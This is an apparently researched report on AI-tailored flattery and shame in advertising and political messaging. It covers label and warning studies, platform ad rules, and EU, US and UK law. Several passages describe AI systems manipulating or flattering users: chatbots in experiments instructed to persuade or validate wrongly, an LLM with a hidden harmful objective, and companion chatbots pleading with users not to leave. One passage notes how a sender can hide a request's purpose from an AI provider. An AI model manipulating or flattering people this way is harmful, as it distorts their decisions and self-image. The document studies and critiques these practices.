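These messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers can assess without knowing who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label might matter more for messages that sound personal or target particular groups. This is plausible for compliments, which mean less if nobody formed the opinion they express. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes experiments in which disclosing AI authorship made little difference for messages tailored to people's personalities. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, source labels also had no significant effect on young people's ratings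 of anti-vaping advertisements.

An AI label may even make people less wary of a political message. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to the opposing side's arguments when they thought the message came from an AI. This could ease political division, but it could also help a campaign overcome voters' suspicion.

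Carrella and colleagues tested a different notice, a pop-up on political advertisements that matched the reader's personality. Across three studies, 1,767 people rated real Facebook advertisements, ten that matched their level of openness to experience and five that did not. Half of the matching advertisements carried the pop-up. In the last two studies, it warned that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

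In the third study, matching advertisements scored 2.84 out of 5 without the pop-up and 2.76 with it, while non-matching advertisements scored 2.65. Carrella and colleagues consider the pop-up's effect too small to matter in practice. But the advantage of matching was also small, and they estimate that the pop-up removed about 12%, 22% and 37% of it in the three studies. Only the reduction in the third study was statistically significant. The warning left most of the advantage in place, but the results don't show that it had no effect. They are also based only on ratings of persuasiveness.

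### Warnings about persuasion and flattery

A warning about the chatbot's motives worked much better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that LLMs can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable benefit.

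By comparison, the warning and labels in the bookshop reduced the persuading chatbot's advantage over the search page by only about 15%. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better because it gave people a reason to doubt what the chatbot told them, whereas a "Sponsored" label only shows which product is sponsored. Their participants also already had opinions, while a reader choosing between unfamiliar novels has little other information. Some participants may also have reported less change because they had just read a warning about manipulation and didn't want to look gullible.

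Neither warning mentioned flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing one that did. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third group's banner also said, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group saw the third group's banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

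The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. The warnings about validation slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and made them less willing to return to it, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, though the study was large enough to make a big one unlikely.

The warnings also didn't change how much people felt understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, while a warning affects only people's considered opinion of the chatbot. That would fit the earlier leaflet experiments, in which people became suspicious but still felt good about the store.

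### Training and live alerts

Training aims to help people spot manipulation without a label. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021) tested the effect of teaching people about their own personalities. According to Carrella and colleagues, this made them better at detecting advertisements aimed at them, but the study did not measure whether it also made them harder to persuade.

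Recognizing manipulation does not always help people resist it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but did not help them tell true from false unless they were also reminded about accuracy. Feeling knowledgeable about AI may not help either. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, those who rated their own AI literacy more highly relied more on the assistant.

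*AI Watchdog* compared advance training with alerts during the conversation. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that manipulated them at set points. At two of these points, the chatbot complimented the participant, for example with "that's a really smart way to approach it", and then made a suggestion. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with them. Nobody received the same suggestions without a compliment, so the compliments may have had little effect on whether people followed them.

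Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed a chatbot's manipulative advice. An animated dog that barked when it detected manipulation reduced the rate from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a reply to each alert had no detectable extra benefit. These comparisons are rough because each group had only about 30 people, and the results combine flattery with four other tactics.

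The largest reduction came from an interface that explained the manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from an LLM with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, named the tactic and revealed the model's objective. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that objective than those of people without the interface.

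The alert could name flattery as one of the tactics, but this result doesn't show how much naming it contributed. People who learn that an adviser has a harmful hidden objective have a strong reason to ignore the advice, whatever the tactic. They would learn much less from a similar alert about a gym, because they already know that a gym wants members.

### Notices that address flattery or shame

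An AI-authorship label does not address flattery or shame, because it discloses who wrote the message but not how the message works on the reader. A targeting notice discloses more of this but could make both worse. In the earlier experiments with "green" products, an advertisement changed people's self-image only if they knew that it was based on their browsing. A notice that the gym chose a reader because of her training record might therefore make its compliment more convincing. A notice on the photo message would confirm to the recipient that a system had picked her out as someone ashamed of her body.

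The warning about validation and the live alerts do address flattery. There is better evidence that the alerts change what people do than that the warning does, but that evidence covers several tactics at once. A warning is even less likely to help against shame, because the photo message still hurts readers who see through it.

A more promising notice would challenge the belief the message depends on. A compliment loses much of its force if the reader learns that 40,000 other people received it the same morning. Shame depends on an imagined audience, so a notice could explain that nobody at the gym had looked at the recipient's photos, and that software had sent the message to 250,000 people based on a guess that was usually wrong.

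## What advertising platforms and AI companies prohibit

A platform can refuse to run a shaming message, while a notice still leaves readers to defend themselves against it. Most big platforms prohibit at least part of what the gym's photo message does, but almost none of their rules would stop the gym from praising people's discipline.

### Meta's rule on personal attributes

In Meta's *Privacy Violations and Personal Attributes*, an undated page of its advertising rules, the company forbids advertisers to assert or imply certain facts about the reader. The list covers people's names, ages, race and ethnicity, and their religious or other beliefs, as well as their sexuality, gender identity, health and disabilities. It also includes money troubles, criminal records, union membership and voting status. Meta gives examples of what it allows and what it doesn't:

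| Attribute | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "Meet seniors" | "Meet other seniors" |
| Physical health | "New diabetes treatment available" | "Do you have diabetes?" |
| Mental health | "Depression counseling" | "Depression getting you down? Get help now." |
| Voting status | "Learn about voter registration" | "Your ballot hasn't been received yet" |

"Meet other seniors" breaks the rule because "other" implies that the reader is a senior. One example, a line urging people to get a spouse treated for cancer, appears as forbidden under health and as permitted under financial status, presumably by mistake.

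Meta's reason for the rule is that people may find such assumptions "intrusive, unsettling or inaccurate". The rule limits what an advertisement reveals about the profile behind it, but not how the delivery system picks its audience. A clinic can't ask "Do you have diabetes?", but it can advertise a new treatment, and the delivery system can learn what sort of people click. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition the rule could make targeted advertising more manipulative, because readers lose a clue that someone aimed the message at them. But the rule also spares readers the feeling of exposure that shame appeals rely on.

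The rule gives odd results for the opening examples. The guilt appeal, "You missed the council vote in May", was the fairest of the campaign's messages, but it is the clearest violation because it states the reader's voting status. The message about everyone else on the street implies the same status. The Michigan letters that listed who had voted would also have broken the rule if they had been Facebook advertisements. Odell's praise for "voters like you" might break it by implying that the reader votes, but "people like you" would be allowed.

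The gym's compliment passes because training habits aren't on the list, and Meta allows "you" and "your" when no listed attribute is involved. Weight isn't on the list either, so the photo message also passes this rule unless Meta counts a soft stomach as a physical health issue.

### Meta's weaker rule on body image

Until mid-2026, Meta had a separate rule that fitted the photo message much better. It barred advertisements for diets, weight loss, cosmetic procedures and other health products from implying or trying to generate "negative self-perception", or suggesting that there was a perfect body to aspire to. *Meta Advertising Policies* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that Meta had removed this language by 23 July 2026. ConductAtlas' previous capture was from 5 May.

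The full text of Meta's *Health and Wellness* names the claims it prohibits, although ConductAtlas describes the replacement as a reference to "unnamed prohibited claims". The policy now bans "statements of inferiority about physical appearance", meaning negative words or questions that attack someone's appearance, body parts or hygiene. It no longer bans side-by-side pictures of weight loss or messages that exploit insecurities about beauty standards, but advertisers still can't show a close-up of someone pinching their fat.

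The old rule covered how an advertisement makes people feel, while the new one covers its content. "Lots of people feel the way you do about photos" could have broken the old rule but passes the new one because it attacks nobody. Even the gym's original line might pass, since it states only that readers saw their stomachs in last year's photos and that everyone else did too, leaving the insult implied. The new rule is more practical in that a reviewer can apply it without guessing what readers will feel.

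Meta's ban on statements of inferiority might not cover gyms, because it applies to weight-loss and weight-gain products and to cosmetic products and procedures. Meta treats health clubs as "general wellbeing" services and exempts them from the rule that advertisements for such products may be shown only to adults. It also exempts photo-editing apps, so the age limit would not stop the app that offers to fix last year's pictures from advertising to a 16-year-old.

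Two general rules might still stop the photo message. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* bans attacks meant to "degrade or shame" individuals, and it bans using targeting options for "predatory advertising practices". Sending the message at eleven at night to people with a suspected eating disorder would seem to qualify as predatory, but Meta doesn't define the term there. The same overview still lists content that generates negative self-perception as prohibited, months after Meta removed it from the detailed rule.

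### Google's limits on targeting

Google deals with shame mainly by restricting who can see the message. It has 21 "sensitive interest categories", which include health, relationship hardships, negative financial status and "imposing negativity". Google's *Personalized advertising*, an older version of the rules with fuller definitions, gives these examples of imposing negativity: body shaming, negativity about physical attributes or social interactions, and suggesting that something bad will happen to users who don't act. The category was still on the list on 3 June 2026, when Google last clarified the policy, according to PPC Land's *Google tightens Demand Gen and Discovery ad serving for sensitive categories* (2026).

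Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising* bars advertisers in sensitive categories from using audiences they have put together themselves. These include uploaded customer lists, lists of past visitors to a website, and "lookalike" groups of people who resemble existing customers. Advertisers can still use audiences that Google has defined, such as people in a certain age group or people who seem to be shopping for a certain product. Google says it builds these without sensitive information.

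Under Google's targeting policy, the gym couldn't upload its list of 250,000 people flagged as ashamed of their bodies and show them the photo message. It could show the same message to one of Google's ready-made audiences, though Google's content rules might prohibit that. The policy therefore prevents the gym from using the profiles to target the shaming message, which is the combination that worries critics most. But it also means that many people without that insecurity could see the message.

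Google forbids advertisers to target people because of a hardship, whatever the advertisement says, but it can't tell from a customer list why each person is on it. If the gym uploaded the 250,000 names with a bland advertisement about class times, Google would have little reason to suspect a violation.

Google would probably not classify a bland gym advertisement as sensitive. The examples in its *Health in personalized advertising* include depression, chronic illness and cosmetic surgery, but not ordinary fitness. The gym could therefore target its own members with an advertisement that compliments them. It couldn't target them one by one, because Google also forbids combining lists and other criteria to reach an "overly narrow" audience. Google doesn't show personalized advertisements to people under 18.

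Google lets campaigns target election advertisements only by location, age, gender and the content of the page or video where the advertisement appears. When Google announced these limits in 2019, Google Ads executive Scott Spencer said the company wanted to improve voters' confidence in the political advertisements they see, Netimperative reported. A campaign can still show one message to young men in one town and another to older women in the next, but it can't choose people by their personality or voting record.

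Odell wouldn't face these limits, because a council seat falls outside Google's definition of US election advertisements. *Political content*, an undated Google page, defines them as advertisements about federal and state offices, parties and state ballot measures. In some states, including Maryland and Washington, Google bans advertisements for local elections. Elsewhere, Odell's messages should still fall into the sensitive category of political content, so the campaign could not upload names from the voter file.

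Google also requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic images, video and audio that make people or events look real, but not AI-written text such as compliments.

### TikTok and Snap

TikTok has kept the kind of rule that Meta dropped. TikTok's *Weight Management and Body Image* (2025), last updated in September, prohibits advertisements that "explicitly shame users about their bodies" or suggest that there is an ideal body type. The rule seems to cover implicit shaming too, because its examples of forbidden content include distasteful messages that may make users feel negatively about their appearance. TikTok allows gyms to advertise, but probably not with the photo message.

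TikTok also forbids claims that looking a certain way will make people more desirable, successful, happy or popular. This is one of the few rules that restrict a pleasant message, but it doesn't cover praise for what people already are.

TikTok doesn't accept political advertising. Its *Politics, Governments, and Elections* (2025), last updated in October, bars candidates, parties and campaign organisations from buying advertisements on any subject, and the ban also covers paying creators to make political content. Only official election bodies can pay to encourage people to vote. TikTok would reject all of Odell's messages as advertisements, including the flattering one, though the campaign could still post them without paying.

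Snap has the rule closest to the gym example. It bans shaming in advertisements and adds that fitness advertisements should not belittle anyone for their body shape or size (*Harassment*, undated).

### Advertisements inside ChatGPT

A further problem with advertising in a chatbot is that the chatbot could do the selling itself, as one did in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues. OpenAI rules this out for advertising in ChatGPT. It says that advertisements run on separate systems from the model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its answers. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, also prohibit advertisers from imitating ChatGPT's voice or appearance.

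OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts using the ages people give and a model that predicts age from signs such as when they use the service and what they talk about. A teenager the model misclassifies as an adult would still see advertisements.

OpenAI's rules on where advertisements can appear go further than those of the other platforms. OpenAI excludes conversations that show emotional dependence on ChatGPT, serious distress, or personal vulnerability such as grief, loneliness, relationship trouble or financial hardship. It also excludes political persuasion and campaigning. If these exclusions work, no advertisement, whether flattering or shaming, will appear in a conversation about a user's loneliness.

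A passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily keep ads out of a conversation. When OpenAI launched ads, it said they could not appear near health topics. Search Engine Journal reported that in April 2026 the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still bars them from sensitive ones. Someone who asks for a diet plan and mentions in passing that they hate their photos might or might not be shown ads.

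OpenAI bans political advertisements and advertisements for health-related products that "prey on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". It may allow workout programmes as ordinary wellness products. It is unclear whether OpenAI would reject the photo message, because the ban appears among the healthcare rules and concerns the product more than the wording.

### Why flattery gets through

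Applied to the opening messages, the rules seem to give these results. The platforms might of course decide differently.

| Message | Meta | Google | TikTok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, praise for discipline | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gym, last year's photos | Unclear | Not to the gym's own list | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Odell, "voters like you" | Allowed if reworded | Not to the campaign's own list | Forbidden | Forbidden |
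| Odell, everyone else on the street | Forbidden | Not to the campaign's own list | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Odell, the missed vote | Forbidden | Not to the campaign's own list | Forbidden | Forbidden |

When a platform restricts Odell's flattery, it does so because the message is political or mentions voting, not because of the praise itself.

Compliments are compatible with the aims that platforms give for their rules. Meta says it wants to promote "positive user experiences", TikTok says it wants to promote self-esteem, and Google says users don't want to see advertisements that exploit their struggles. People hide or report advertisements that insult them, but they have no reason to complain when they feel flattered. If Eylon and Heyd are right that flattery harms people by giving them a false picture of themselves, the people it harms are unlikely to report it.

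Rules against deception also do little to limit personalized flattery and shame. OpenAI requires advertisements to be truthful, but its examples concern capabilities, prices, results, affiliations and comparisons with other products. If a gym tells 40,000 people that each of them is unusually disciplined, it is making a claim about its readers that no reviewer could check.

A ban on flattery would also be hard to write. "You deserve a holiday" and "for people who care about good coffee" both flatter the reader, and a rule that prohibited them would also prohibit much of ordinary advertising. A platform might do better to forbid advertisers from attributing a personal quality to readers based on their data unless the data support it. The gym could then praise people who had trained three mornings a week, but could not send the same praise to everyone on its mailing list. This rule would address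 false praise, but not true praise that exploits someone's loneliness.

### Reviewing thousands of variants

The platforms say they check advertisements before anyone sees them and keep checking afterwards. Meta says its review is mostly automated and usually takes less than 24 hours. The review can cover the text, images, targeting and landing page. Users can report advertisements that get through, and Meta can restrict the accounts of advertisers who break the rules. OpenAI uses LLMs and other classifiers to review the advertisement and the advertiser, and passes some cases to human reviewers. It doesn't run advertisements its systems can't evaluate.

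These are real safeguards, and human reviewers could not keep up with the number of advertisements LLMs produce. But neither company claims to catch every violation. Meta warns that its review "may not detect all policy violations", and OpenAI has a procedure for advertisements that should not have run.

Shaming advertisements are harder to block when a model can generate many variants. Suppose the software catches 95% of them, and the gym's model writes 50 versions of the photo message. If the software judged each version independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 92%. In practice, similar versions would tend to pass or fail together, and the platform might close the gym's account after dozens of rejections. But the gym needs only one approved version, and the auction then favours whichever approved version gets the most clicks.

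Making the software stricter also makes it reject more harmless advertisements. Suppose 1% of a million advertisements are shaming, and the software catches 95% of those but wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. It would stop 9,500 shaming advertisements and 19,800 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. Platforms earn money from the harmless advertisements, which gives them a reason to prefer narrow rules and lenient software.

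Checking each advertisement separately also misses anything that depends on several of them. For example, a reviewer might approve both a hurtful message and the compliment that follows it a day later.

### What outsiders have found

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for shaming or flattering advertisements. The best figures on Meta's enforcement concern its rule that advertisers must declare political advertisements. In 2022 the computer scientist Victor Le Pochat and colleagues published an audit of 33.8 million Facebook advertisements. Among advertisements not declared as political, Facebook missed 61% more political advertisements than it flagged. In the United States, 55% of the advertisements it flagged were not political.

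The audit is now old, and Meta's software has presumably improved. But shaming advertisements are probably harder to recognise than political ones, because political ones usually name a candidate or an issue, while the photo message mentions only a stomach.

In February 2025, a WIRED investigation quoted by Mind Matters found that advertisers could use Google's advertising tools to find lists of people with chronic illnesses. One list linked more than 140 million mobile devices to opioid use. Google said its policies "do not permit" the use of such lists, but did not answer when asked whether a data broker had broken the rules by offering one. The investigation does not show how many advertisements reached the people on the lists. Still, a policy on sensitive targeting is weaker than it looks if advertisers can find forbidden lists in the system.

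Platforms' public advertisement libraries give outsiders some way to check. Meta's library shows every advertisement currently running. For political and social-issue advertisements, it also shows who paid, a spending range and information about who saw them, and keeps the advertisements for seven years. Meta's overview describes no such record for ordinary advertisements.

A researcher could therefore find the gym's photo message while it was running, though it could be gone a month later. Even then, the researcher might not know that the delivery system had shown it mostly to the quarter of people who respond most strongly to shame. Even for political advertisements, data about the whole audience doesn't show what the sender or platform had inferred about each person. To find that out, an auditor would need data from the platform or from volunteers who share what they see.

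### Messages that no advertising platform reviews

Meta's advertising rules apply only to advertisements bought through Meta or shown on its services. Meta doesn't review emails and campaign texts or include them in its ad library, yet they are the easiest messages to tailor. Odell's message about the missed vote would break Meta's rule if it ran as an advertisement, but the campaign can text it to everyone on the voter file who didn't vote.

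The main company rules for these messages cover what people can use an AI model to write. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services to manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or run political campaigns. Anthropic relaxed its ban on campaign material in September 2025 but still forbade deceptive political content and the targeting of voters. Google's December 2024 policy mainly addressed deception, such as impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama 4 models forbids users to deceive people or present the output as written by a human. These companies revise their policies often, so the details may have changed.

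OpenAI's policy would forbid all of Odell's messages because they are campaign material. Anthropic's would probably allow a leaflet that praises the whole town, but not a separate compliment for each voter based on the voter file. The gym's photo message would exploit a vulnerability if the gym wrote it for people it believed to be ashamed. All four policies would still allow the compliment about discipline.

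An AI company can notice tailoring more easily than an advertising platform can, because it sees the instructions as well as the result. A request to write to 40,000 people about their insecurities is easy to recognize. But a careful sender can leave out the purpose and ask for a friendly reminder to someone who "sometimes feels self-conscious in photos", which a well-meaning personal trainer could also request.

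Campaigns' use of AI in the 2026 midterms doesn't prove that they broke these rules, since companies' policies differ and a campaign can choose its supplier. A campaign can also run a downloaded model on its own computers, where the model's developer can't see the output.

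## What the law says about manipulative advertising and political messages

AI companies may not notice a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, but the campaign still has to obey the law. The laws described here restrict lies, pressure, serious harm and the use of certain personal data. They don't ban flattery or shame by name, so a tailored message is unlawful only if it involves one of those four things. The EU has rules on all four. US federal law mostly restricts lies, and the US Constitution protects political messages more strongly than commercial ones.

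### Pressure and vulnerability in EU consumer law

The main EU law on selling to consumers is the 2005 *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*. It applies to any business that advertises to consumers, whether a person or a model writes the text. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, including a blacklist of tactics that are always unfair. A broader clause bans any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' behavior.

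For a shame appeal, the main question is whether it is aggressive. The directive treats harassment, coercion and "undue influence" as aggressive. A business exerts undue influence if:

1. it has a position of power over the consumer;
2. it exploits that position to apply pressure, even without physical force;
3. the pressure significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision;
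4. the consumer is likely to make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made.

Suppose the gym is in the EU and sends its message about last year's photos to people its software has flagged as ashamed of their bodies. The gym arguably has power over them, because it knows or guesses something they never told it, and it uses this to apply pressure. Some of them will probably sign up when they otherwise would not have. It is harder to show that the pressure significantly limits their ability to decide.

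In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice considered a phone company whose customers had to sign their contracts while a courier waited. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, and that undue influence requires enough pressure to force the consumer's will. Someone who can delete a gym's advertising message is under less pressure than someone with a courier at the door, but the gym would have a weaker defence if it sent the message every night.

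Courts normally ask how an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant, would react. If a business aims its advertising at a particular group, courts consider an average member of that group. The directive also protects groups that are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the business could have foreseen the effect on them. An eating disorder probably counts as an infirmity, but disliking photos of oneself probably doesn't.

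When courts decide whether a practice is aggressive, they also consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. In the earlier example, the gym's software is right about only 28% of the people it flags, so it is unclear whether the gym would count as knowing about a misfortune.

The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive interprets it more generously for consumers. Wiggin (2022), a law firm, notes that the guidance describes vulnerability as "dynamic and situational" and that a manipulative design can break the rules even if nobody intended it to manipulate. In one of the guidance's examples, a business detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly. The leaked Facebook document described a very similar practice in 2017. However, courts don't have to follow the guidance.

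The gym's praise for discipline would probably be lawful. The directive allows exaggerated claims that nobody is meant to take literally, and its rules on false information cover subjects such as the product, its price and the seller, but not the reader's character. The claim that the reader's slot "is open until Friday" is the most likely to get the gym into trouble. If the gym would still accept her on Saturday, it has used a false deadline to rush her, which is on the blacklist. A regulator would not have to show that the deadline had influenced anyone.

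### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the consumer directive, Article 5 also covers political messages.

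Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans a manipulative AI system only if it uses a prohibited technique that materially distorts someone's behaviour, and that behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices explain each part of this test.

The act prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. One example in the guidelines is a system that writes highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. The ban can apply even when people notice the influence, if they can't control or resist it. On this point the act is closer to Noggle, who thinks manipulation can be obvious, than to Susser and colleagues, who define it as hidden.

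The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, so a model that learned to shame people because it was trained on clicks could be covered. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the system's supplier took suitable precautions.

To count as distorting behaviour, the technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently, or be likely to do both. Authorities usually assess the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they can assess the effect on a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. This could matter for the photo message, which might overwhelm a few readers while hardly affecting most.

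Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. An ad that left someone with an unwanted gym membership and a miserable evening probably wouldn't qualify, but one that caused a relapse into an eating disorder would.

The harm also has to result from the distorted behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply if the photo message makes someone feel terrible but doesn't change what they do, even if the gym's software flagged them wrongly. It might apply if the person began skipping meals.

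Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the behaviour still has to cause significant harm or be likely to. According to the European Commission, such situations can include extreme poverty, heavy debt and temporary unemployment, and disability can include long-term mental impairments, which might cover a long-standing eating disorder. Ordinary shame about one's body doesn't qualify, except perhaps in teenagers, whose age makes them vulnerable.

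The guidelines don't count loneliness as a protected vulnerability because anyone can experience it, though they say that exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a). In the opening section's example, a campaign writes to a widower every week about how much the candidate values his judgement. The harm is serious enough for the act to apply if the letters lead him to give away his savings, but almost certainly not if he gives €10 a month and looks forward to the letters.

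The gym's compliment would be legal under the AI Act. The guidelines say that using AI to personalise advertisements isn't inherently manipulative, and that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high. But they describe it as manipulation to secretly infer consumers' emotions in order to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Sending the photo message at eleven at night because readers feel worst then uses a similar method.

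### Platforms, sensitive data and minors

Article 26(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 28(2) bans advertisements based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

These rules apply regardless of the advertisement's content. If a platform chooses readers by inferring that they have an eating disorder, it can't show them either the gym's compliment or the photo message. Inferred data can count as sensitive because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the protection covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. But the protected categories, like Meta's own exclusions, leave out many common insecurities.

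Article 25 prohibits platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, a ban that could apply to confirm-shaming buttons. But according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the article excludes practices already covered by the consumer directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

These platform rules don't apply to emails the gym sends directly, but the GDPR does. The gym needs a legal basis for keeping profiles, will usually need explicit consent to use health data for marketing, and must stop direct marketing to anyone who objects. The GDPR may be a more practical defence against a shaming email than any rule on manipulation, because an investigator can check what data the gym used without having to establish how the reader felt.

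The largest platforms also have to assess and reduce the risks their advertising systems create. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the Digital Services Act had so far not made it clearer how well the platforms' measures work, so outsiders still can't tell how many messages like the gym's get past them.

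### The 2026 amendment and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not address manipulative advertising. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) by the law firm Abreu Advogados. A marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not change.

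The AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Chatbots generally have to tell people they are talking to an AI. Senders have to label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, so the gym doesn't have to label its compliment. Even text published for that purpose doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

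On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate it before it can become law, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

If adopted as proposed, it would extend several of the existing rules:

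- The definition of vulnerability would include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement.
- The ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every business with an online interface, and not just platforms.
- The bans on using sensitive data to target advertisements and on profiling minors would also apply to businesses that aren't platforms.
- The Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

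Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. They also point out that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects. This could help regulators act against companion chatbots that plead with users not to leave.

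The ban on manipulative interfaces might not cover the photo message, because the text of the advertisement manipulates the reader, not the design of a website. A general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities would have suited it better. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission's impact assessment preferred an option that included such a ban, but the blog did not find it in the proposal's article on advertising. The next article would protect vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices. The proposal could therefore bar a business from charging someone more because she is vulnerable, but not from using that vulnerability to choose her advertisement.

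### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is likely to affect their choices. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

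Neither of the gym's messages contains a false claim about what the gym sells, unless the Friday deadline is invented. Telling 40,000 people that each of them is unusually disciplined is a false claim about most of them, but the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to influence their decision to buy. It might treat the compliment as ordinary sales talk.

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no lie. Congress defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small injury to a large number of people can be substantial. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case against the photo message would therefore be difficult, because its main harm is that it makes people feel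 bad. The FTC would need evidence of another harm, such as illness or wasted money.

Some recent FTC cases have involved emotional pressure, but their legal basis was usually deception or a lack of consent. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling hard. Under the settlement, Amazon can no longer ask customers to decline by clicking "No, I don't want Free Shipping", a mild form of confirm-shaming.

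That month the FTC also sued the company behind Sendit, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. It alleged that the app sent users provocative messages from people who didn't exist, then sold subscriptions by falsely promising to reveal who had written them. The messages exploited teenagers' worries about what others thought of them, but the FTC could object because the messages were fake.

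In September 2025 the FTC also ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. In December 2025 the agency withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. The withdrawal suggests that the FTC would hesitate to hold the maker of a writing tool responsible for a customer's shaming advertisements.

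### Consumer law and advertising codes in the UK

The UK replaced its version of the EU directive with new rules under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* lists 32 practices that are always unfair and describes separate bans on misleading information and on aggressive practices that use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The analysis of the gym's messages is therefore much the same as in the EU.

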